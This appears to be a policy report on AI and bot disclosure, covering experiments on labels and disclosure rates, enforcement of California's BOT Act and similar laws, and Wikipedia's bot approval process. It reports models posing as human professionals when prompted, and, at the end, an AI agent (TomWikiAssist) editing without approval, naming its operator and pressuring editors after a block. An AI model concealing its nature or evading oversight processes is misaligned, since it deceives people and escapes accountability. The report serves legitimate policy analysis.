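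Disclosure can also leave the person dealing with the agent worse off. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019), 698 people played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. The partner was either a person or a learning algorithm, and the researchers told about half of the participants the truth about which it was and lied to the rest. Bots presented as human drew more cooperation than real humans did. Revealing that the partner was a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points and eliminated the bots' advantage. Telling another 190 people that players do better when they treat the bot like a human made essentially no difference.

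Players who cooperated more also tended to earn more, so their distrust of bots probably cost them money. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues ask whether people might agree to let some machines hide what they are, much as orchestras audition musicians behind a screen. They insist that the people who deal with the machines would have to make that choice, but point out that a machine reveals itself by asking for permission to pass as human. Their argument is weaker for an agent that contacts strangers on a client's behalf, because the client may gain at the stranger's expense. Some of the customers who hung up on the sales bot may have avoided a financial product they didn't need.

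The sales experiment implies that firms have a strong incentive to hide that a seller is a bot. If an undisclosed bot makes 100 sales a week, a disclosed one makes about 20. A firm will give up the other 80 sales only if it expects to lose more by hiding the bot, through fines or damage to its reputation. A firm that discloses also falls behind rivals that don't, so voluntary disclosure is likely to be rare in sales.

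### Whether a label protects the reader

A label seems to matter much less when an AI writes an argument for people to read. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o supporting one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. Participants were told that an expert AI model wrote it, that a human policy expert wrote it, or nothing about the author. The messages moved support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale.

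Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, and the label made no significant difference to how far their views moved. It may have had a small effect, but it is unlikely to have reduced the shift by more than about 1.7 points compared with no label. Older participants' views, however, moved about three points less with the AI label than with the human label.

Earlier findings were mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes one experiment in which people found arguments labeled as AI-written significantly less persuasive than identical arguments labeled as human-written, especially when the supposed human was an expert. In another, participants rated an openly artificial source as less competent but were just as willing to use its advice. The most relevant comparison for a disclosure law is between an AI label and no label, because people's own posts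 would normally carry none. Gallegos and colleagues also chose topics on which few people hold firm views, and prompted the model for evidence-based arguments. They expect an AI label to reduce persuasiveness more if AI messages come to rely on personal stories.

All of these experiments test the effect of one message on one reader. An operator who runs 500 accounts posing as separate voters gains mainly from the apparent number of supporters, and labels would remove that gain even if each post stayed just as persuasive.

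A notice that explains a possible motive has worked better than a bare label. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans each talked with a model instructed to change their mind on a political topic. Some first read a short warning that such models may present information selectively, which included the sentence "They can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate." The warning reduced the change in belief by 48% (plus or minus about 11 percentage points), a modest average effect of about two points on a 100-point scale. It did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI.

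In the second experiment, some participants also read which way the model would argue. This worked no better than the general warning, although the groups were too small to rule out a modest difference. Participants were paid and had to pass attention checks, so a warning would probably have less effect in a busy inbox. An operator who wants to persuade people has little reason to add a warning voluntarily.

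### Whether agents admit to being AI

Staufer and colleagues found that most widely used agents have no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI. This is partly because makers of business products generally leave it to the customer to tell people they are dealing with an AI. Only three of the 30 products studied support watermarks on the media they generate.

Other researchers have varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model before any conversation, to test how models answer when the question comes up. Their results come from test conversations, which differ somewhat from conversations with finished products.

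Gausen and colleagues asked six text models 20 versions of the question, such as "Are you a human?", under 35 system prompts, ten times each. *RealityTest* used questions that its human participants wrote or spoke. It gave 17 text models and 6 speech models roles such as a bank's customer service agent, with no instruction about disclosure. The text models disclosed that they were AI in 8% to 92% of answers, and the speech models in 10% to 57%. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 92%, GPT-5.1 86% and GPT-4o only 13%, while all the Google models were among the lowest. The wording of the question accounted for more of the variation than the choice of model, so two customers who ask the same agent in different words may get different answers.

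In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) tested whether 16 open-weight models would disclose that they were AI without being asked directly. He gave the models a human profession and asked how they had acquired their expertise. A model in the role of a neurosurgeon described medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations.

| Test | Standing instructions | Answers that disclosed an AI |
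|---|---|---|
| Gausen and colleagues, six text models | Be a helpful assistant | Almost all, for most models |
| | Be a named 20-year-old woman | Under 50%, for most models |
| | The same, and never say you are AI | Under 1.5% |
| *RealityTest*, the three best text models and three best speech models | None | 75–91% |
| | A role | 52–78% |
| | Never say you are AI | 3–27% |
| Diep, 16 open-weight models | None, or be an AI assistant | 99.8–99.9% |
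| | A human profession | 36.2% |

An operator can therefore turn off disclosure with one sentence, or accidentally weaken it by giving the agent a human name and job.

An operator can also raise disclosure by adding one specific sentence. When Diep added "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" to the neurosurgeon's instructions, disclosure rose from 22.7% to 66.6%. A general instruction to prioritise honesty raised it only to 26.2%. The specific sentence increased disclosure in most models but reduced it in a few. Such a sentence also doesn't reliably override an instruction to conceal. When Gausen and colleagues put "Always disclose you are AI when asked" before instructions to conceal it, disclosure stayed below 25%.

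### A notice for an agent that emails strangers

Suppose a marketing agency runs an AI agent for a client, Corran Homes, which buys houses and resells them. Both companies are invented. The agent writes to owners who have not put their homes up for sale. Its first email might begin like this:

> **Subject:** Automated message from Corran Homes about 14 Quay Street
>
> An AI program wrote this email for Corran Homes, which would like to buy your house. No person checked it before it was sent. The program is designed to get Corran a good price, so please check its figures with somebody independent. To talk to a person, ring Ruth Adeyemi on the number below.

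The notice is in the subject line because phones list subjects before anyone opens a message. "AI program" is clearer than "virtual assistant", which can also mean a person who works remotely. Following Orchinik and Rand, the sentence about price warns the owner about the motive behind the message as well as its author. The agent has no human name, and its instructions include Diep's line about answering honestly. The agency's mail software adds the notice to every message, including replies, so it appears even if the model omits it. The software also sets the Auto-Submitted header, a standard field that lets other programs recognize automatic email.

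An owner who opens the email on her phone sees the notice at once. If she forwards the agent's third reply to her son, he sees the notice too. She may still accept a low offer, because knowing that an AI wrote an argument doesn't make it less convincing.

The notice does not reach a neighbour whose own AI assistant reads his email and tells him only, "Corran Homes offers £210,000 for your house." He rings Ruth Adeyemi, assuming that she looked at the house and chose the figure. The agency could word the offer as "Corran's AI program offers £210,000", so that a summary is more likely to mention the AI. Beyond that, he depends on his assistant's developer having made it check the header and tell him what it found.

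## How bot disclosure laws have been enforced

California's BOT Act took effect on 1 July 2019, and there is no sign that anyone has enforced it. Seven web searches found no action by the state's Attorney General or a local prosecutor, and no private suit that relied on the Act. The searches did not cover court dockets, so they could have missed a complaint that listed the Act among several claims. A warning letter or private settlement would probably leave no public trace. *Bolstering Online Transparency Act*, a timeline by the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, ends on the day the law took effect.

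In July 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Los Angeles County District Attorney settled for $5 million with NGL Labs, whose app lets people receive anonymous messages. They alleged that NGL sent its users computer-generated messages that seemed to come from people they knew, then sold them a subscription that promised to reveal the senders. The alleged conduct resembled what California's BOT Act covers, since it involved automated messages, a hidden author and a sale. But the charges that the FTC announced concerned deceptive practices, children's privacy and subscription billing. If older laws can reach such a case, prosecutors have little need for the BOT Act.

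### Why the Act is hard to use

The Act contains no penalty of its own and gives victims no right to sue. Shortly after it passed, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine wrote in *Siri* that it expected prosecutors to use California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL). The UCL forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and breaking another statute counts as an unlawful practice. The Attorney General and many local prosecutors can seek penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, along with orders to stop the practice and return money.

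California courts have often counted violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law by the number of victims. At up to $2,500 per violation, a bot that misled 2,000 customers could cost its operator up to $5 million. The Attorney General sought $2,500 per violation under this law when he sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' alleged intrusions into other organisations' systems, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026).

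A bigger problem is that the UCL covers less than the BOT Act does. It applies to business practices, and running fake voter accounts out of political conviction is hard to describe as one. The Act's election provisions may therefore carry no penalty unless a paid consultant ran the bots. Private plaintiffs face a stricter test, because they can sue under the UCL only if they lost money or property, and can recover only what they lost. A customer who bought a decent sofa at a fair price from a chatbot posing as a person has lost very little, and a voter who argued with a bot has lost no money or property. Stricke (2020), in *People v. Robots*, described how to enforce the Act through the UCL and the law of fraudulent deceit, and concluded that suits over commercial bots were most likely to succeed.

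Private lawyers also have better statutes to choose from than the BOT Act. Eliza Taylor phoned a Domino's restaurant, and an AI ordering assistant from a company called ConverseNow handled the call. She brought a class action under California's wiretapping law rather than complaining that nobody told her about the AI, according to Wilson Sonsini's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025). She alleged that ConverseNow had intercepted and recorded her call, and a federal judge refused to dismiss the case in August 2025. The wiretapping law lets a plaintiff claim $5,000 per violation without proving any loss. The BOT Act offers no damages and probably doesn't cover phone calls, since it applies to websites and apps.

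Intent is also hard to prove. The evidence that an operator meant to deceive people is in scripts, design documents and staff emails. Prosecutors need a reason to demand these records, and they have none when an undisclosed bot passes as human.

Anonymous operators make enforcement harder. A plaintiff who doesn't know who runs an account has to sue a "John Doe" and ask the court for a subpoena that makes the platform identify the operator. Stricke notes that the First Amendment limits such subpoenas. In defamation cases, California courts have made plaintiffs produce evidence for each element of their claim before unmasking an anonymous critic. If a court applied that rule to the BOT Act, a plaintiff would need evidence of the operator's intent before learning the operator's identity.

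The Act also protects only people in California, and Perkins Coie's *I Am Robot* (2019) points out that it is often difficult or impossible to tell where someone online is. A large company can easily avoid this problem by labeling its bots everywhere. That may partly explain the lack of reported enforcement, since the companies that are easiest to sue can also comply most cheaply.

Nobody knows how many operators comply with the BOT Act, because there is no list of the accounts it covers. California does have a list of data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, because they must register with the state. *Privacy Without Remedy* (2026) reports that most registered brokers did not meet the transparency requirements of the state's privacy laws. Since most of these companies fell short even though the state knew who they were, it would be rash to read the lack of BOT Act cases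 as a sign that operators obey it.

Even a prosecutor who could win might reasonably spend the time on other cases. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) finds the same weakness in AB 2013, a California law that requires AI developers to publish information about their training data and also depends on the UCL for enforcement. It recommends that legislators name one agency to enforce a disclosure law and fund it properly. It also warns that pursuing missing disclosures can draw staff away from worse conduct. That warning seems fair when a shop's chatbot lacks a label, but much less so when bots pose as a crowd of voters, because most of the harm then comes from the missing label.

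### AB 410's penalty and how the bill ended

Assembly Bill 410 would have fixed the main defects in California's bot disclosure law. In spring 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added an enforcement clause that would have let the Attorney General, district attorneys, county counsels, city attorneys and city prosecutors seek a civil penalty of $1,000 per violation. This was less than half the maximum under the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), but prosecutors would no longer have had to prove intent or bring the case under a statute about business.

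LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025) records that the Assembly passed the bill by 77 votes to 2 on 3 June and that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by 13 to 0 on 15 July. On 18 August the Senate Appropriations Committee moved it to the suspense file, where bills with a notable cost wait for a single day of decisions, and on 29 August the committee held it there. The bill did not move again, and the two-year session is now over.

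The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 410* (2025) estimated the cost to the courts as "unknown, potentially significant", depending on how many cases prosecutors filed, and gave no total. The only specific figure it gave was about $10,500 in staff time for an eight-hour day in court. Penalties for eleven violations would add up to roughly the same amount, although the money would not necessarily go to the courts. The state's Department of Justice expected no significant cost from this bill alone, but warned that it would ask for more staff if many similar bills passed together.

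Cost may therefore not be the whole explanation. Oakland Privacy had opposed the bill in the Assembly, but by July the California Senate Judiciary Committee listed Microsoft as a supporter and reported no known opponents. Committees rarely explain their decisions on bills on the suspense file, so it is unclear whether opposition played any part.

AB 410 would still have left victims unable to sue. Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025) describes SB 243, a narrower law from the same Legislature that allows private suits over companion chatbots for $1,000 per violation. The Assembly committee's staff conceded that bad actors would probably not disclose their bots whatever the law required, but hoped that labels on everyone else's bots would make people more alert.

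### Enforcement in other states, Germany and the European Union

Maine's Chatbot Disclosure Act, in force since September 2025, avoids several of California's problems. A business must tell consumers that they are not dealing with a person if its bot might mislead them into thinking they are. According to DLA Piper (2026), a plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the bot misled or injured anyone. Cooley adds that the act is enforced under Maine's unfair trade practices law, which gives private people a limited right to sue. If disclosure suits become common in the United States, they are likely to start in Maine.

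No case under the bot disclosure rules of New Jersey, Utah or Germany is widely known. This finding is less certain than the one for California, because the seven searches covered only the BOT Act, and the press could easily miss a small fine in Utah or a letter from a German media regulator. Utah's consumer protection agency can fine violators of the state's AI disclosure law up to $2,500 per violation without going to court first. But when Utah sued Snap in June 2025, partly over its My AI chatbot, it relied on its general consumer and privacy statutes, much as the prosecutors in the NGL case had.

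Article 50 of the EU's AI Act carries a far larger penalty, up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. National authorities have been able to enforce it only since 2 August 2026, and four months is too short to judge their record. For comparison, the EU's data protection law began to apply in May 2018, and the first large fine, €50 million against Google in France, came the following January, after campaigners filed complaints in the law's first days.

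*Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) points out that because the EU's disclosure duty falls on the provider of the AI system, an authority doesn't have to unmask whoever is using the bot to enforce it. The authority can open an account with the product, start a conversation and check whether a notice appears. This also avoids most arguments about intent.

### Automated conduct that did lead to penalties

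Authorities have punished other kinds of automated or mass-produced deception online. The best-known statute is the federal BOTS Act of 2016, which has a similar name to California's law but requires no disclosure. It forbids getting around the security measures and purchase limits on a ticket seller's website, and selling tickets obtained that way if the reseller took part or should have known. The table lists cases under the act alongside cases over fake followers and fake public comments.

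| Date | Defendants | Basis | Sum imposed | Sum payable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | Devumi, a seller of fake followers, and its owner | New York law | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| October 2019 | Devumi's owner and companies again | FTC Act | $2.5 million | $250,000 |
| January 2021 | Three New York ticket brokers (Cartisim, Just In Time Tickets, Concert Specials) and their owners | BOTS Act | Over $31 million | $3.7 million |
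| May 2021 | Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media, over fake comments | New York law | $4.4 million | $4.4 million |
| May 2023 | LCX, Lead ID and Ifficient, over fake comments | New York law | $615,000 | $615,000 |
| August 2025 | Key Investment Group, a Maryland ticket broker, and three executives | BOTS Act | None at filing | None at filing |
| September 2025 | Live Nation and Ticketmaster | BOTS Act and FTC Act | None at filing | None at filing |

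The BOTS Act sets penalties and designates the FTC to enforce it, but the FTC brought its first cases more than four years after the law passed and the next ones four and a half years after that. The brokers in the 2021 cases owed only about 12% of the judgments against them because they could not pay more, and Devumi's owner paid a tenth of his judgment.

The FTC alleged that the three brokers it sued in 2021 had bought more than 150,000 tickets through hundreds of Ticketmaster accounts in invented names, using software to hide their network addresses. Brokers are easier to trace than people who post abuse on forums, who might stay anonymous permanently with the same disguises. A broker has to pay for every ticket, usually by card, and then resell it, so the ticket seller's records and the resale listings both lead back to the business.

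The FTC's case against Key Investment Group shows that it is much easier to prove an act than to prove that a program did it. The FTC alleged that the company bought at least 379,776 tickets in about fourteen months, and that it once used 49 accounts to get 273 tickets to a Taylor Swift concert with a limit of six per buyer. The company had already sued the FTC to prevent the case, arguing that it did not use bots. That argument may not be enough, because the BOTS Act, despite its name, forbids evading ticket limits by any means. A case under California's bot disclosure law, however, fails if the account is not automated.

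In January 2018 the *New York Times* reported that a company called Devumi had sold customers more than 200 million Twitter followers, using at least 3.5 million automated accounts, some of which copied the names and pictures of real people. The reporters used business and court records, and traced the company to an office in Florida, although its website gave an address in Manhattan. New York's Attorney General opened an investigation immediately after the report. The FTC's later complaint counted more than 58,000 orders for Twitter followers, all from buyers who had left payment details with Devumi.

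The fake comments sent to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in 2017 took longer to trace. The agency had invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. New York's Attorney General concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake. About 8.5 million came from a campaign that broadband companies had paid for. Marketing firms had promised to recruit real supporters, but several made up people's consent or copied names from lists they already held. The FCC was slow to share its logs, but the Attorney General's office could subpoena the contractors and follow the contracts and invoices from one to the next.

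### Whether authorities only act where money leads to a firm

In all of these cases, the defendant was a company that somebody had paid, which suggests that authorities act when they can trace payments to a known firm. Over nine million of the fake comments supported net neutrality, and a 19-year-old college student submitted about 7.7 million of those using software that generated names. Investigators identified the student but announced settlements only with companies, so having a business to fine may matter more than being able to find the operator. Another possible reason is that the student's names were invented, while the marketing firms used the names of real people, who could complain.

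In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a recorded call in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. These were not sales calls. Investigators traced them through the phone companies that had carried them, and a magician told reporters that a political consultant, Steve Kramer, had paid him to make the recording. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million, and the carrier Lingo Telecom agreed to pay $1 million. Kramer's payment to the magician helped expose him, but the tracing began with the phone network's records of which company had passed each call to the next. Websites have no comparable system for passing a complaint back to the source of a post.

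The California Attorney General's suit against OpenAI, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, doesn't fit the money theory either. OpenAI is a known and wealthy firm, but its agents were not selling anything to the organisations they are accused of attacking.

Payments to an operator are also not enough by themselves to bring enforcement. Shops that run unlabelled sales bots are easy to find, and customers pay them directly, yet California has apparently never brought a BOT Act case against one. In the cases in the table, by contrast, someone outside the company had noticed a concrete wrong, such as missing tickets or a stolen name, and the authority had a law that penalized it. The sample is small and leaves out operators nobody found, so it can't show how often investigations failed.

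An AI agent that edits an encyclopedia or argues on a forum would usually lack all of these features. Its account is free, it sells nothing, and the harm is mostly volunteers' lost time. Under the UCL, a volunteer who spends a weekend reverting its edits has probably not lost money or property. The site would have no invoices for a regulator to trace, and the operator may be a private person with too little money to justify a fine.

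Such an agent often does leave a payment trail, but with the developer of its model. Unless its operator runs a downloaded model on her own computer, she probably pays a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic for each use, and the developer has her account and card details. The forum's moderator has no right to see those details and usually can't tell which developer to ask. A prosecutor could subpoena them, but would first need a law that the agent had broken. A disclosure law aimed at such agents would therefore need to give somebody a way to trace a post to the developer's records, and a good reason to try, because a higher penalty alone would change little.

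Until then, enforcement against these agents falls to the sites themselves.

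## How Wikipedia approves bots before they run

English Wikipedia requires bot operators to ask permission before their bots edit. Volunteers run the whole procedure without statutory backing. Their main sanction is to block the account, but this stops the bot immediately and requires no proof that the operator meant to deceive anyone.

The Bot Approvals Group, made up of technically skilled editors whom the community has approved for the job, decides which bots may run. As of May 2024, Wikipedia's bot policy counts a program as a bot if nobody needs to make further decisions once it is running. A tool that suggests edits for a person to accept one at a time is "assisted editing", which the policy treats more leniently. The group settles doubtful cases, and editors may treat someone who accepts suggestions at high speed as a bot. Approving each edit without thinking is therefore less likely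 to exempt someone from Wikipedia's bot rules than it would have been to exempt them from California's AB 410.

### From request to approval

Suppose an editor called Harrow wants a program to add the month to "citation needed" tags so other editors can find the oldest ones.

Harrow first opens a separate, recognisably automated account, perhaps HarrowBot, and links its user page to Harrow's own account. On that page, Harrow must also describe the bot's task and state whether it runs by itself, and when. Harrow can stay pseudonymous, since the policy requires the operator's Wikipedia account, not a legal name.

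Then Harrow files a public request that describes precisely what the bot will do and links to discussions where other editors supported the idea. Under the policy, operators are expected to be editors in good standing with experience of the kind of work they want to automate, so a newcomer would struggle to get approval. The bot must also be harmless and useful, and must not waste the site's resources.

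Anyone can comment on the request, including people without an account. The policy warns that agreement among a few editors on a quiet page has often caused trouble once more people noticed. It therefore encourages operators to announce their plans to the editors whose pages the bot will affect.

A member of the Approvals Group then sets the length of a trial, during which the bot edits real articles slowly enough for people to check its work. Harrow has to review the edits and repair any damage. If something goes wrong, the group can extend the trial until people are confident in the bot. The group can also skip the trial for simple, uncontroversial tasks and quickly refuse the kinds of requests it usually turns down.

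If the group approves the task, a bureaucrat (an editor who can change other accounts' rights) gives HarrowBot the "bot" flag. The flag relaxes some technical limits and hides the bot's edits by default from the list of recent changes that volunteers watch for vandalism. Approval therefore reduces the scrutiny each edit gets, which is a good reason to hold the trial first.

The approval covers only that task. Harrow can fix a fault in the program without asking, but would normally need to file a new request before the bot could remove tags as well as date them. If both Harrow and the bot are inactive for two years, the approval expires after a week's notice. Any administrator may block an account that runs automated tasks without approval. Harrow can experiment freely only on test pages and Harrow's own user pages.

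The checks are stricter for bots that can delete pages or block people. The operator must already be an administrator, the community must approve the task before the group looks at the program, and the operator must show the code to any administrator who asks.

### The driving licence comparison

The policy quotes an editor called Headbomb, who compares approval to a driving licence: "If you drive without one, you can get in trouble", even if you drive well. A licence also doesn't entitle the driver to run people over, and the Bot Approvals Group can revoke a bot's approval.

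Wikipedia's approval rule is workable because volunteers can stop an unapproved bot without first showing that its edits are bad. This saves them from reading hundreds of edits to make a case against it. Approved bots also make mistakes, and an old approval doesn't excuse their operators from repairing the damage.

Approving a bot differs from licensing a driver in a few ways. A driving licence lets its holder drive anywhere, whereas a bot's approval covers only a specific task. Unlike a driving examiner, the Approvals Group also considers whether the bot is useful and whether other editors want it. And a police officer can stop a car to check the driver's licence, but Wikipedia's editors can check a bot's approval only if they realise it is a bot.

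### ClueBot NG's trial in numbers

Recognising vandalism takes judgement, unlike adding a date to a tag. In November 2010 the bot ClueBot NG began a trial in which it undid suspected vandalism on live articles. Older anti-vandalism bots looked for signs such as blacklisted words and caught only 5% to 10% of vandalism. ClueBot NG learned from a large set of edits that people had already labelled as vandalism or constructive.

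According to Wikipedia's *User:ClueBot NG* page, a neural network gives each edit a score between 0 and 1, and the bot undoes the edit if the score is above a threshold. A person sets the false-positive rate, which is the share of good edits that the bot may wrongly undo. Software then uses human-checked edits that were not part of the training to find the threshold that catches the most vandalism without exceeding that rate.

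ClueBot NG's developers started with a false-positive rate of 0.5% and soon halved it, so that the bot wrongly undid one good edit in 400. Good edits far outnumber bad ones, as an editor called Stepheng3 pointed out in the trial discussion, Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010). If a tenth of all edits are vandalism and the bot undoes 60% of that, then 2,500 reverts a day include about 90 good edits, or one in 28. Most of the editors wrongly reverted were newcomers, and Stepheng3 thought that someone whose first contribution vanished within seconds was unlikely to return.

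Crispy1989, who wrote the detection software, replied that nobody had shown that these people left. He argued that halving the work of the volunteers who hunt vandals would free them to write articles. Another editor, Peter Karlsen, wanted the bot to pass its scores to human patrollers, who would decide for themselves. He also suggested a rate of 0.1%, and on 29 November Crispy1989 raised the threshold to aim for it.

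Stepheng3's assumptions imply about 40,000 edits a day, 4,000 of them vandalism. The catch rates in the table come from the bot's page and differ slightly from those in the 2010 discussion.

| Share of good edits the bot may undo | Share of vandalism it catches | Vandalism undone per day | Good edits undone per day | Vandalism left for people per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 55% | 2,200 | 90 | 1,800 |
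| 0.1% | 40% | 1,600 | 36 | 2,400 |

The stricter setting saves 54 good edits a day but leaves 600 more acts of vandalism for people to find, or about 11 for each good edit saved. Whether this is worthwhile depends mostly on how often a wrongful revert drives away a newcomer. In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2013) later named the tools that reject newcomers' edits among the key causes of falling retention, which supports Stepheng3's side of the argument.

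The bot makes fewer errors than the table suggests, because it does not undo trusted editors' changes. It also normally undoes the same person's change to the same page only once a day, so a newcomer whose edit was wrongly undone can make it again.

The evidence for the new rate was thin at the time. The developers tested the bot on 963 good edits, and it would have undone none of them. But a bot that wrongly undoes 0.25% of good edits would get the same result about one time in eleven. Crispy1989 acknowledged that the sample was too small to set the threshold accurately. The later figures come from a random sample in which at least two people reviewed each edit.

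Running ClueBot NG on live articles also exposed a fault that a single error rate would have hidden. In one case the bot undid an editor's repair and restored a vandal's edit that had replaced a whole section with an obscene phrase, because its training data contained few or no examples of people undoing vandalism. An administrator can stop the bot by changing one word on a public page. Somebody did so during the trial to protest the error rate, and relented about a day later.

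The group approved the bot. It had passed five million edits by 2018.

### How well the approvals have worked

ClueBot NG went down four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) compares those periods with normal ones. Without the bot, bad edits stayed up almost twice as long, though people did eventually remove them. Approving the bot therefore sped up the removal of bad edits, but Wikipedia could manage without it during repairs.

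Approved bots can still undo each other's work. *Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) studied 13 language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to 2010. On English Wikipedia, the average bot undid other bots' edits 105 times over the decade, while the average human undid other humans' edits three times. Some pairs of bots kept undoing each other's edits for years.

In *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, Geiger and Halfaker (2017) reanalyzed data from an earlier study of "fights" between Wikipedia bots and found that the great majority were routine maintenance. For example, when someone renames an article, a bot updates the old links that redirect to it. If someone then changes the name back, a second bot restores the earlier redirects, and this is counted as one bot reverting another. Their finding is convincing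 because the earlier study looked only at whether a page had returned to an earlier state, not at why. Some bots did clash, however, and the approval procedure is poorly suited to predicting this. Each request describes one bot, so a trial reveals a clash only if the other bot happens to visit the same pages.

Withdrawing an approval has been more contentious than granting one, because by then the operator has put work into the task and some editors rely on it. The arguments tend to be about whether the task is worth doing. In February 2023, the editor ScottyWong asked the wider community whether a bot should stop replacing outdated formatting codes that all major browsers still supported (*Village pump (policy)/Archive 179*, 2023). The policy discourages bots from making changes that readers can't see, because they clutter the lists that volunteers check, but it makes an exception for "egregiously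 invalid" code. Editors mainly disagreed about whether the outdated code was bad enough to qualify for that exception.

The operator can also lose permission to run bots. In 2012 the Arbitration Committee, an elected panel of editors that settles the site's worst disputes, barred one of the most prolific bot operators from all automated editing because he had repeatedly broken restrictions on making trivial changes in bulk.

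In all these cases, the bots' operators had come forward. Nobody has a good count of the bots that run on Wikipedia without approval, so it is unclear how much of the site's automation the procedure covers.

### Changes that depend on context

Wikipedia's bot policy bars unsupervised bots from making context-sensitive changes, which could be right on one page and wrong on another. The ban covers spelling fixes, because an operator can't list in advance every case in which a fix would be wrong. Wikipedia's *Bots/Dictionary* gives the example of "Dr. Suess", which is usually a misspelling of Dr. Seuss, the children's author, but could correctly refer to Dr. Hans Eduard Suess.

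Sometimes only a dispute shows that a change depends on context. In May 2011, an editor complained about Yobot, a bot that replaced the codes for Greek letters with the letters themselves (*Bot policy/Archive 25*, 2011). This does no harm in a passage of Greek, but a single capital alpha in an English sentence looks just like an A, so the next editor can't tell which it is. After a week without a decision from the Approvals Group, the editor who had complained took the complaint elsewhere. Wikipedia's bot policy now lists such replacements as context-sensitive wherever the letter would be hard to identify.

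The policy allows two exceptions. One is for operators who can show that no errors will occur, for instance because the bot will work once through a complete list of changes prepared beforehand. The other is for tasks that the community has agreed to let run unsupervised. The policy's example is undoing vandalism at an accepted error rate, as ClueBot NG does.

An AI agent falls under the ban almost by definition, because people use agents where a fixed rule won't do, so an agent's edits depend on what it finds on the page. English Wikipedia's policy also has a more specific rule that bots should not assign categories to people, which an agent would break if it moved a writer from "Novellists" to "Playwrights".

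An agent whose edits differ from one run to the next can't qualify for the first exception. It could in principle qualify for the second, and ClueBot NG is an encouraging precedent, since it too learned from examples and its developers often couldn't explain a particular mistake. But ClueBot NG only decides whether to undo an edit. People can usually agree afterwards on whether it was right, so a trial produces an error rate that they can debate.

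An agent that expands articles could invent a quotation, misread a date or rely on a weak source, and editors would disagree about what counts as weak. They couldn't tell from a single error percentage what they were accepting. The group could measure an agent with a much narrower job, such as deciding whether a web page still supports the sentence that cites it. But for a job that narrow, the operator might as well write an ordinary bot that asks an AI model one question.

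Agents would have trouble with other parts of the policy too. A request has to describe the task precisely, and a goal like "improve articles on forecasting" is too vague. Agents typically reply to messages themselves, but under the policy, operators should not use the bot's account to answer messages about the bot, because people who complain should reach a person.

One clause of Wikipedia's bot policy fits AI agents that act on a user's instructions well. If a bot lets other people direct its edits, it must publicly name the Wikipedia user behind each one and verify that user by a method that is hard to fake. The user must also know enough about the site to give sensible instructions. A company whose agent edits for thousands of customers could comply by making each edit through the customer's own Wikipedia account, which the policy prefers.

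### TomWikiAssist

In the first week of March 2026, a new account called TomWikiAssist began editing articles about AI safety and long-term forecasting. It also created several articles, including "Long Bets", "Constitutional AI" and "Scalable Oversight". Volunteers who check new articles recognised the style of an AI model and raised the matter on 6 March. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* gives the fullest account of what happened next.

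The account soon admitted that it was an AI agent, built with Anthropic's Claude model and the OpenClaw framework. It added a notice to its user page promising that it took responsibility for checking its facts and sources. According to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026), it also admitted that it had not sought approval as a bot. One editor posted a string of characters meant to make Claude models stop responding, and the agent stopped. Another editor blocked the account.

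Blocked accounts can usually still write on their own discussion page. Within a week, the editor who had blocked the agent asked what its purpose had been, and the agent gave a long reply that included the full name of its supposed operator. Wikipedia strictly forbids editors to reveal each other's real identities, but it was unclear whether the name was correct or whether anyone had broken this rule.

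An editor posted the stopping string again, but this time it failed. The agent accused the editor of misconduct, citing the site's civility rules because the editor had called it a "clanker", an insult for robots. It described the string as harassment and the questions about its operator as an attack on a private person. Because the block prevented it from filing a formal complaint, it asked uninvolved editors to file one. The site then removed its access to the discussion page as well.

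The agent continued to discuss the block on its blog and on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where it accepted that the block was fair but objected to being questioned. "That's not a policy question. That's a question about agency," it wrote, in a post that the security firm Malwarebytes quoted. On Wikipedia it is a policy question, because the policy makes the operator answerable for everything a bot does. In 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*, the agent defends its edits by pointing out that they cited verifiable sources. By Headbomb's comparison, good sources don't excuse editing without approval, just as good driving doesn't excuse driving without a licence.

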